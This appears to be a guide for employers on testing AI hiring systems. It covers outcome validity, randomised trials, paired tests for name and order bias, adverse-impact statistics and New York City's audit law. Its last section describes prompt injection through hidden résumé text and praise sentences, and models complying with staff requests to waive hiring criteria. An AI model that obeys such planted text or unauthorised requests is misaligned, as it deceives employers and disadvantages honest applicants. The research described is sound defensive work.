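The employer can test the system against real outcomes by having it score past applications, say from two years ago, and checking whether the people who scored higher went on to do better. This takes only weeks because the outcomes already exist.

The main practical problem in testing a system on past decisions is that the files may include information added later. Personnel files often contain an updated résumé, a later job title or a note from a manager, and a system that reads any of these will seem to predict an outcome that the file already reveals. The employer has to rebuild each file as it stood on the day of the decision. It should also set some cases aside until the prompt and cut-offs are final, because if a team adjusts a prompt until it fits 200 old cases, that fit is weak evidence that the prompt will work on other cases.

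Past cases can't show how the rejected applicants would have done. An algorithm trained on past hires will keep recommending people who resemble them, so the firm never learns whether the algorithm was wrong about everyone else. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman used historical applications to simulate an algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants it is uncertain about, so that the firm interviews some of them and learns from the result. According to the summary in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), the algorithms would have selected candidates with higher hiring potential than those recruiters chose. "Hiring potential" here refers to whether the firm would have hired the person after an interview, so the firm's own judgement is still the outcome measure. An employer willing to take more risk can gather the missing outcomes directly by taking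 on a few rejected applicants at random.

### Silent running

In silent running, the system scores live applications while recruiters work as before and never see its scores. Months later, the employer compares the system's scores and the recruiters' scores with the outcomes. Nobody can tune the system to results that don't exist yet, and the applications are current, which matters now that many applicants write theirs with AI. If recruiters do see the system's scores, their choices will drift towards the system's, and the employer will partly be comparing the system with itself.

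Avery and colleagues ran a large test close to this one. They advertised three real jobs in the United States in 2024, for programmers, web designers and content creators, and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to a recorded interview, in which the applicant answers five set questions alone, on audio or video. A widely used commercial AI tool and professional recruiters both scored the 1,019 interviews in the main sample, using the same criteria. The recruiters didn't know about the AI.

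The tool used a language model older than modern LLMs to analyse the transcript, and a second model, trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, to turn the analysis into a score. It did not analyse faces or voices. About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found around 80% of them.

The first column of figures below shows how much likelier each outcome was for applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher, and the second does the same for the recruiters' score. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.)

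| Outcome about a year later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Had found work, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Held a senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

The recruiters' last two figures are indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers put both scores into one calculation for new jobs, the AI score kept almost all its predictive power, while the recruiters' score lost most of its own.

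The paper describes the AI scores as generally at least twice as predictive as the human ones. That fairly describes their relative sizes, but both are small. The correlation with getting a new job was about 0.14 for the AI scores and about 0.08 for the recruiters' scores. The direct test of the difference between them was only suggestive for new jobs and for finding work. It was clear for seniority, the only one of the three outcomes that the researchers had not committed to before the study began.

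Their data also suggest why the recruiters did poorly. A recruiter's score for the first answer correlated above 0.8 with the same recruiter's scores for each of the other four, whereas the AI's scores for different answers correlated at around 0.5. Adding the later answers steadily improved the AI's predictions but hardly improved the recruiters'. The recruiters may have formed an impression from the first answer and stuck to it. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on, and nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale.

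An employer could act on these findings without AI by having recruiters score all the candidates' answers to one question before moving on to the next, and by spreading the scoring over several mornings. Part of the AI's lead came from weaknesses in the human process that could be fixed.

### Whether LinkedIn shows job performance

Avery and colleagues chose career outcomes partly because they are available on LinkedIn for almost every applicant, including those this employer didn't hire. Their study therefore largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes, but career outcomes give little direct evidence of how well someone works.

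Getting a new job is a success for most people looking for one. But on this measure, a person who lost a good job and took a worse one counts as a success, and someone whose employer persuaded her to stay with a pay rise counts as a failure. An applicant with a senior title a year later may already have held it when she applied. Some people don't update their pages, although the results barely changed when the researchers looked only at people recently active on the site.

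The more serious problem is that people usually get jobs by doing well in interviews. A tool that scores interviews may therefore predict who will do well in other employers' interviews, even if interview skill has no connection with the work. The recruiters did worse on the same test, so the AI was picking up something they missed. An employer could use its own performance records to find out whether that was competence or polish. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that the tool predicts success in the job market, but weak evidence that it predicts how well people will do the work.

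### Applicants who never reach the test

Validity is measured only on the people who were scored, and a new process can change which people those are. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it. In the live group, which had only 94 people, 68% attended. In the group with no interview, 85% clicked a link to confirm that they were still interested. Clicking a link takes little effort, so the fairest comparison is between the two kinds of interview.

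Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those in the top quarter on a commercial résumé score, 70% attended the live interview and 40% completed the recorded one. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although the AI then gave women higher scores than the recruiters did. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's.

The recording put applicants off more than the AI did. Telling them that AI would assess them lowered completion by a further 3 points, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 606 people with suitable skills read an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those invited to a live one guessed 21%. The recorded group also rated the process as less fair. An employer that invites only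 a few applicants to record answers might keep more of them by telling them how few were invited.

A test that starts with completed interviews misses applicants who never completed one. The employer should track everyone from application onward and compare the final hires, because a more accurate score is less useful if the applicants being ranked are weaker.

### Random assignment

The strongest test is to randomly assign applicants to the old or the new process. The two groups are then alike on average, so any later difference between them must come from the process or from chance. The employer can compare the overall results of each process without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

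*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest such hiring trial covered so far, which Zhao and Wei call "unusually direct outcome evidence". A recruitment firm in the Philippines randomised 67,056 eligible applications for entry-level customer service jobs into three groups. A human recruiter interviewed one group, an AI voice agent interviewed another by phone, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. The main results compare the 13,557 applications assigned to a human with the 40,103 assigned to the AI.

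In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer. The trial therefore tested only the use of AI to gather evidence, and its results do not support using AI products to score or reject candidates.

| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Offers per 1,000 applications | 87 | 97 |
| People who started work, per 1,000 | 56 | 66 |
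| People still employed after a month, per 1,000 | 46 | 54 |
| Share of starters still employed after a month | 82% | 82% |

The first three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm's recruiters had expected otherwise, and 48% of them predicted that retention would be worse with the AI. But the last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that once people had started work, those interviewed by the AI were no more likely to stay than those interviewed by a human. The headline 17% increase in retention came from the AI group producing more offers and from more of the people who accepted an offer turning up for work.

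Extra offers are valuable to this firm, which hires everyone who clears a quality bar and always needs more staff. But an employer with ten vacancies wants the ten best people, and the trial doesn't show that AI interviews would find them.

The AI's interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for human interviewers, and drew out more of the kind of conversation associated with job offers. Jabarian and Henkel think recruiters therefore had better information. Recruiters may instead have been more lenient with interviews they hadn't conducted themselves. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave them slightly higher marks, 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90, even though the applicants' language test scores were slightly lower. If leniency explained the additional hires, those hires should have been worse, but they were no worse on one-month retention. Another possible explanation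 is that the AI could hold interviews sooner, which helps when applicants have approached several recruitment firms at once.

There is less evidence on performance. The closest measure in the 2025 version is why people left. The employer initiated about 41% of departures in the AI group and 42% in the human group, mostly for absence or failed performance checks. According to the abstract of a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), hired workers' productivity did not decline. So the AI interviews brought in more workers, but their quality was apparently similar rather than better.

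About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, and 7% had technical trouble. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, but they had lower test scores than those who picked a person. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment firm. The paper discloses this and states that the firm had no part in the analysis. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI is probably best suited for now to high-volume, structured roles.

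The choice of comparison group also affects what a trial can show. In *Better Together* (2025), Aka and colleagues studied applicants who had a live interview with an AI agent before people evaluated them. The comparison group had no interview at that stage, as Avery and colleagues explain. If the interviewed applicants do better later on, the cause may be the extra interview rather than the use of AI to conduct it. An employer that already interviews everyone learns more from Jabarian and Henkel's design, while one that picks finalists from résumés alone learns more from *Better Together*.

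### What better selection is worth

A small rise in validity can be worth a lot of money when an employer hires many people. Personnel psychologists estimate the yearly gain by multiplying five numbers:

gain = people hired × years they stay × increase in validity × value of one standard deviation of performance × average standardised score of those selected

The fourth number is the difference in yearly value between an average employee and one who is better than about 84% of colleagues. The fifth is how far the average score of the people hired is above the average for all applicants, which is larger when the employer can be more selective. If the employer hires the top 100 of 1,000 applicants, the gap is about 1.755 standard deviations.

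Suppose a system has a validity of 0.3, the old process had a validity of 0.2, and a standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year. The gain for each year the new staff stay is 100 × 1 × 0.1 × $20,000 × 1.755, or about $351,000, before subtracting the cost of the system.

The formula can also be used to estimate the cost of losing applicants. Suppose an employer replaces live interviews with recorded ones and gets the completion rates that Avery and colleagues found. For every 1,000 people who would have attended a live interview, only about 590 finish the recorded one. The employer then has to select 100 people from 590, so the average score of those selected falls to about 1.49. The gain falls from $351,000 to about $191,000, and it falls further if the best applicants are the most likely to drop out.

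These results are only as accurate as their inputs. The $20,000 is usually an estimate, and the formula assumes that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. The validity, which the employer set out to measure, is often the least certain input. With 200 hires whose outcomes are known, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.13. A measured validity of 0.3 could be anything from about 0.17 to 0.42, and a measured 0.2 could be anything from about 0.06 to 0.33.

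This means the employer can't tell whether it has gained money. If the system and the recruiters scored the same 200 people, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.43, as in Avery and colleagues' study, the 0.1 difference in validity has a margin of error of about 0.14. The yearly result could then range from a loss of about $145,000 to a gain of about $850,000.

The employer would need outcomes for about 800 people scored by both processes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1. If each process scored a separate group, the employer would need about 1,400 people in each. Both numbers would be higher after accounting for the narrower range of scores among people already hired.

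Few employers hire 800 people for one kind of job in a year, so most will depend partly on evidence from elsewhere, which may be scarce. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 companies that sold hiring assessments, of which only one had published validation studies. When a vendor has results from other clients, the buyer should ask what job they concern, how the vendor measured the outcome and whether it is offering the same version of the system. Willingness to commute may predict who stays at a call centre in Manila but not which nurses stay at a hospital. A smaller employer can still run constructed pairs on its own vacancies, score its applicants silently for a year or two, and keep the system's authority low while it collects the outcomes.

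## Testing for discrimination and arbitrary differences

A system can predict performance well on average and still treat two equally good applicants differently because of their names or the order of their files. Validity tests rarely reveal this, so an employer has to test for it separately.

The basic method is paired testing. The tester changes one thing that should not matter, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the result changes. A retailer could submit an application from a candidate named Amina twice, once under her own name and once as Emily. If only one copy gets an interview, her qualifications can't explain the difference.

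| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a difference may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's name | The rest of the application | Different treatment by race, sex or another group |
| The order of the files | The files and the instruction | An advantage for being first or last |
| The wording of the instruction | The files and the criteria | Results that depend on phrasing |
| Nothing, but the system runs again | Everything | Random variation |
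| Who wrote the text, a person or an AI | The facts about the applicant | A preference for a style of writing |

One pair proves little, because the system might have changed its answer anyway. Testers therefore run many pairs and measure both the average gap between the versions and how often individual decisions change.

### What human recruiters do

Economists used paired testing on employers long before anyone used it on LLMs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the two best-known experiments. In one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% callback rate for the Black names.

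Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. White names had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points among applications for the same kind of job at the same employer.

An employer can test its own recruiters in a similar way by adding invented applications to a practice exercise. Each recruiter should see only one version of a résumé, since most people would notice the same career under two names.

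### Fourteen models and one changed name

Gao and colleagues had 14 LLMs screen applicants for entry-level jobs. They took about 6,000 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Each model was given one applicant at a time and had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview. The researchers ran a similar test with men's and women's names on 13 of the models.

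The table shows seven of the models. A pair counts as split if one applicant got a yes and the other a no.

| Model and release date | Said yes | Race gap, in points | Split pairs, race test | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 2.1 for White names | 5.8% | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | None clear | 9.5% | 5.8 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | 3.0 for Black names | 15.2% | 0.8 for women |
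| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | 1.0 for Black names | 9.2% | 2.1 for women |
| Qwen3.5 397B, February 2026 | 49% | 1.0 for Black names | 5.6% | 0.6 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | None clear | 7.4% | None clear |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 1.6 for Black names | 5.9% | 0.7 for women |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Its answer was yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443. If the names had made no difference, these pairs would have split about evenly. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names and four showed no detectable gap. The other two appeared to favour Black names slightly, but their gaps were not statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many models.

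Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suspect that developers overcorrected in the later stages of training, when they adjust how a model behaves. The newer models' results support the claim that a pro-White gap is no longer typical. The evidence for a reversal between generations is weaker, because only one of the models tested dates from before 2024 and the researchers did not test the effect of training. Models from the same company also differ. The larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months after Llama 3.1 8B, had no clear race gap. An employer therefore can't tell which way a system is biased from its age or its maker.

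The test was also simpler than real screening. The models received each employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no list of duties to compare with the applicant's experience. One model, GPT-oss-120b, approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The size of a model's gap is hard to compare with the human figures. The paper notes that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points in the field experiment. But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of White-named applicants and 90% of Black-named ones, whereas most applicants in Boston and Chicago heard nothing. When nine in ten people are accepted, a two-point gap makes little difference proportionally to the chance of acceptance, but it made rejection about a quarter more likely for Black-named applicants.

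Audits of older models produced conflicting results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 that found favouritism towards women and minorities, and other work from 2024 that found penalties for minority applicants. Some of these studies used the same one-at-a-time design. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that a set of models from 2023 and 2024 were more willing to hire women than men with identical résumés, but that most of them suggested lower pay for the women. An employer that uses a system to shortlist people and to propose salaries should therefore test it on both tasks.

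### Small average gaps can hide many changed decisions

GPT-5.4-mini looks neutral in the table because its errors cancel out. It favoured the White-named applicant in 871 pairs and the Black-named one in 904. For about one in six of the applicants it rejected, it accepted the same application under another name.

The names may not have caused all of these changes. LLMs can give different answers to the same request, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If a model departs from its usual answer in 2% of runs, two runs of the same file will disagree about 4% of the time. The tester should measure this background rate by submitting some files twice unchanged, and attribute only the disagreement above that rate to the names.

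Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four older LLMs write nearly a million résumé summaries, with each résumé appearing under eight names and each version run twice. As a control, they compared the differences between names with the differences between two runs under the same name. The factual sentences stayed largely stable when the name changed. The last sentence of each summary, which judged how well the applicant suited the job, varied more, and the largest changes were concentrated in a small share of cases. This variation carried over to simulated hiring decisions that an LLM made from the summaries, but no group consistently gained or lost.

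Nghiem and colleagues call this pattern symmetric instability and warn that audits of group averages can miss it. The instability matters to applicants even if no group loses overall. If Amina is rejected arbitrarily, it doesn't help her that somebody else's arbitrary acceptance balances her rejection in the average.

Paired tests need large samples, but these are cheap to produce. If the system decides differently on the two applications in 7% of pairs, a tester needs about 5,500 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one percentage point. Detecting a three-point gap takes about 600 pairs. With 200 pairs, the tester can reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more. At $0.50 for each application the system processes, 5,500 pairs cost $5,500, far less than it would cost to find out how 800 new employees turned out.

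### How the employer asks for a judgement

A test can't detect bias if the system's answers hardly respond to anything. In their first study, Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking an LLM to judge résumés:

- a verdict of shortlist or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist of qualifications, each marked present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés, with ties allowed
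- a ranking of four résumés

For 14 jobs in India, the researchers removed required qualifications from a suitable résumé and ran each version 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs for which the average result fell after they removed one qualification and after they removed three.

| Model | Verdict | Grade, 1 to 5 | Score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1, then 5 | 9, then 10 | 12, then 13 |
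| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7, then 12 | 13, then 14 | 11, then 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0, then 2 | 6, then 10 | 11, then 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, then 11 | 11, then 13 | 14, then 14 |

In 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron shortlisted the applicant just as often after evidence of three required qualifications was removed from the résumé. A test that changed only the applicant's name would probably find no bias in these decisions, because even serious gaps in the résumé rarely changed them. The scores changed more often, but this counts any fall in the average, however small, so some of the falls may be random.

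All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. These two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues also tried all 24 possible orders of four résumés, and the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last.

An employer comparing two people can run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. Trying every order becomes impractical for longer lists, since even six files have 720 possible orders. Scoring each file separately avoids the problem.

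Scores still need to be tested separately for the effect of names. Roy and colleagues put 80 Indian names on each résumé and found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and other surnames, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. With two required qualifications missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although both names had scored 85 on the complete version. At 73, the cut-off that best matched this model's own verdicts, Duraisamy would pass and Nadar would fail. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some differed in the opposite direction, so they are evidence of instability, not bias against one group.

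One model, Nemotron, scored résumés differently depending on the applicant's name, although the paper summarises its name tests as showing "little or no bias". The appendix reports a test with 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups, in which 29 comparisons between groups showed significant differences, all in Nemotron. Nemotron's median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An average across the four models would have made these differences harder to see.

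### How a test can hide bias or create it

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether a result from research on charitable aid also holds for hiring. In that research, LLMs favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If hiring systems behaved the same way, an employer could get an audit to show bias for or against minority applicants by choosing its format.

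Researchers gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the yes-or-no decisions differed between Black and White names by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. These tests did not show the reversal seen in charitable aid.

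They also found that an audit can hide bias. When the models had to rank four copies of one application under different names, they declared a tie every time. They also tied every set in which the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties between names don't show that the models are fair. The instruction allowed equal ranks, and the texts were practically identical. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias, so they may behave differently in actual use.

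The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by putting four applications of different quality in each set and rotating the names so that each ethnic group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single set looked like an audit, and the models' responses identified it as one, unprompted, only 2% of the time. A bias would still show up as a pattern across many sets.

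Another part of their study shows how an audit's design can make a system look biased. After the researchers reworded the instruction, Black-named applicants averaged 3.01 on the five-point scale and White-named applicants 3.43, a gap of 0.42 points. But the schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, and the ones assigned to White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording almost disappeared. An employer can make the same mistake by testing different names on different résumés.

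Rewording the instruction did not detectably change the racial gap in that study, but it can change how strict a system is. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking older models to give reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. An employer that adds a request for reasons should recheck its cut-off.

List order also affected the rankings in this study, but applicants listed first gained about 0.11 places, the opposite of Roy and colleagues' result. This estimated advantage was larger than any demographic effect on the rankings, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Because the direction can vary, an employer needs to measure the order effect in its own system.

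An auditor can check whether a test is sensitive enough by planting a known bias and seeing whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted several in the medical rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. They found no bias, but could have missed small ones. Their finding is also based on only 12 basic applications in each field, with names as the only sign of a person's group. A vendor that reports "no bias found" should be able to state the smallest bias its test would have detected.

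### Applications written by AI

Applicants increasingly use LLMs to write their applications, and the employer may use the same LLM to judge those applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) starts from 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was common, and tests whether LLMs favour résumés they generated over equivalent ones by people or other LLMs. It reports evidence that this preference can distort how LLMs evaluate candidates.

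Such a preference rewards applicants for guessing which model the employer uses. It could also disadvantage equally qualified people who write their own applications or can't afford the better tools.

An employer can test whether a screening model favors its own writing with applications from before 2022. The screening model and another company's model each rewrite every application without adding facts, and both then score the original and the two rewrites. A person should check a sample of the rewrites, because changing "helped with payroll" to "managed payroll" changes the experience the applicant claimed. Both models may prefer the rewrites to the original simply because they are clearer, but if each prefers its own rewrite to the other's, self-preference is the more likely cause.

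Once applicants use AI, a polished résumé is poor evidence of how well they write. For jobs that involve writing, a short supervised exercise is better evidence, and the résumé can then be scored only on its facts.

### Selection rates among real applicants

Paired tests use invented or altered applications, so the employer also needs to check the outcomes of real ones for adverse impact. Adverse impact means that one protected group has a substantially lower selection rate than another, whether or not the employer intended it.

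The usual American measure is the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, selecting one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a system shortlists 60 of 300 men and 21 of 150 women. The selection rate is 20% for men and 14% for women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the system fails the rule.

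The numbers are small, though, and chance alone might have produced the gap. A standard check divides the difference between the two rates by the amount they would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 81 out of 450, or 18%. This makes z equal to 0.06 divided by 0.0384, or about 1.6. If men and women had equal prospects, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap as unlikely to be chance when z is above about 2.

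| Applicants in each group | Selected | Rates | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 150 | 60 and 21 | 20% and 14% | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 and 1,500 | 600 and 210 | 20% and 14% | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 2,000 and 1,800 | 20% and 18% | 0.90 | 3.6 |

The ratio measures the size of the gap, and z indicates how easily chance could explain it. In the first row, shortlisting three more women would have brought the ratio to 0.80. The employer has no firm evidence of a problem yet, but it should look at the rejected files and keep counting. With ten times as many applicants, the ratio is the same but chance is no longer a plausible explanation, so the employer needs to find the cause.

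The last row passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is almost certainly real. An employer that checked only the ratio would miss it, even though closing it would mean selecting 200 more people from the second group.

The ratio can also mislead when an employer checks one stage at a time. If a résumé screen and an interview each have a ratio of 0.85, both pass, but their combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails. The ratio also depends on how many people the system accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted almost everyone, so its race gap gives a ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku accepted roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79, and was the only model in Gao and colleagues' tests to fall below four-fifths.

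The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law in the United States, may soon withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines behind the rule. It sent a final rule that would do this for review on October 16, 2026. National Law Review notes that the underlying liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep selection data by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that stopped collecting these data could no longer calculate either measure for its real applicants.

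### Why a valid system can be unfair

A system can be fair without being valid, or the reverse. A lottery gives every group the same chance but does not predict performance. A good test of payroll skills may predict performance well and still produce adverse impact if one group has had less access to training.

Outright discrimination can also leave validity almost unchanged. Suppose two groups of equal size are equally able, and a system with a validity of 0.300 gives everyone in one group a bonus of a fifth of a standard deviation. Its validity falls only to about 0.299, far too small a change for an employer to notice. But if the employer hires the top 10%, it hires about 11.7% of the favoured group and 8.3% of the other. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, so the system fails the four-fifths rule.

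Some employers try to prevent discrimination by removing names from applications, but other details carry some of the same information. A graduation year reveals approximate age, and a neighbourhood, a school or a language may suggest ethnicity. Gaps in employment are more common among women who have raised children and people who have been seriously ill, so a system that marks down gaps can disadvantage mothers even if it has no data on applicants' sex.

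Paired testing works for these proxies too. The tester can add a two-year break to an application, keep the total experience the same, and see how much the score falls. The result is harder to interpret than that of a name test because a gap may be relevant to the job. Someone away from payroll work for two years may have missed changes to tax rules. The employer can resolve this by asking applicants about current tax rules and telling the system to ignore the gap.

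The employer can also have separate software try to guess applicants' sex from the files without names. If the guesses are much better than chance, the files still contain clues that the screening system could use. Removing every clue would often remove useful evidence too, so the employer should keep checking selection rates. To do this, it needs to collect demographic data separately and keep them hidden from both the system and the recruiters.

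### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires many employers to publish selection rates of this kind for automated tools that assess candidates for hiring or promotion. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, the employer's main duties are to commission an independent audit each year, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

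The audits can reveal adverse impact by sex and by race or ethnicity because they compare how often a tool selects people in each group or gives them high scores. They don't test whether the tool predicts performance, or whether the same applicant would get a different result under another name. A tool that made many arbitrary decisions could still have equal selection rates, and the published summary wouldn't show the problem.

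An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may not use a covered tool, so a missing audit shows little. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to his newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, which makes them unlikely to complain.

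RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department's own compliance reviews were inaccurate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately, but has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Until it does, employers shouldn't treat the lack of penalties against a vendor's other clients as evidence that its tool is fair.

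## Preventing applicants, bidders and staff from steering the result

The tests described so far do not account for people trying to influence the system. Applicants and bidders want to win, and a recruiter may want to help a friend. People can already steer human decision-makers through flattery, favours or pressure. Using an LLM gives them another way, because anyone who writes text the model reads may be able to change its judgement without changing the facts.

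### Why a résumé can act as an instruction

When an employer asks an LLM to judge a job application, the software combines the employer's criteria, the recruiter's request and the applicant's résumé into one text. The model predicts what should come next from all of it, so it may follow an instruction in the résumé as though the employer had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

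Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can remove by sending commands and users' data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that there may never be an equivalent fix for LLMs because they make no internal distinction between commands and data. He recommends limiting what a manipulated model can do, and suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

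### How often applicants try it, and whether it works

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés for text that software extracts but a human reader can't see. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company with an author on the paper. About 1% contained hidden text. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text was professional content such as lists of skills, and the rest contained instructions to a model. Some applicants were already hiding text in 2019, before LLM screening was common. In the longer-running of the two datasets, the share of résumés with hidden text peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

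The true share could be higher. The researchers hand-checked 100 résumés that both of their detection methods had passed and found no hidden text. But that result is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed résumés, which would be more cases than the methods detected.

Text that adds no qualifications can change an applicant's ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally experienced, adding one sentence of praise raised a résumé by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, close to the maximum of 4.5 for an applicant who starts in the middle. With GPT-4o-mini, the gain was 0.6 places. The benefit shrank as more applicants added such a sentence, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80%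 of them did.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation can occasionally put a weaker candidate above a stronger one, but one of their results suggests it can happen more often. In pools where half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, a less experienced applicant whose résumé contained an explicit instruction rose 6.5 places on average when DeepSeek ranked them. If the model normally placed the less experienced half at the bottom, that would lift a typical applicant in that half from eighth to first or second. The test used older models, one job description and no safeguards, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in current products.

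### Requests from an employer's own staff

An employee may also ask a system for an exception he has no right to grant. In their second study, Roy and colleagues tested this on the four LLMs from their scoring experiments. They used 56 résumés. Each of 14 jobs had two suitable résumés and a version of each with three required qualifications removed. An ordinary user then asked the model to drop a required qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person.

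When the prompt contained the hiring rule but nothing about who could change it, the models complied 65% of the time. Adding a rule that nobody could change the criteria, or that only certain users could, reduced compliance to 6%. Marking the user's words to distinguish them from the employer's instructions reduced it to about 1%.

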